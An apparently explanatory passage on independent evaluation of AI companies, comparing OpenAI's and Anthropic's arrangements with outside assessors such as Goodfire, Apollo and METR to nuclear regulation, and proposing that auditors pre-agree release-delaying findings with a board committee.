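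OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. One of them, Goodfire, will study the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. In ONR's terms, Goodfire's work would count as production excellence, while Apollo's published reports would be closer to independent confidence building. Both are worth having, but a company should not present production excellence work as independent confidence building.

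Giving evaluators access does not guarantee that outsiders can check their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. METR then assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was allowed to state its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep information from other developers, which is a legitimate concern. Nuclear suppliers also keep design details out of public documents, but the regulator sees those details and makes the decision.

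Under the accord, no regulator has that role. Desai explains that a company's own team would deal with the risks an auditor finds, supervised by an independent committee of its board. An ONR inspector who finds a safety case inadequate can withhold permission, but an auditor hired under the accord can only report. Auditors would have more influence if they and the board committee agreed, before the auditors saw any results, on a list of findings that should delay a release, and if the auditors published that list with their report.
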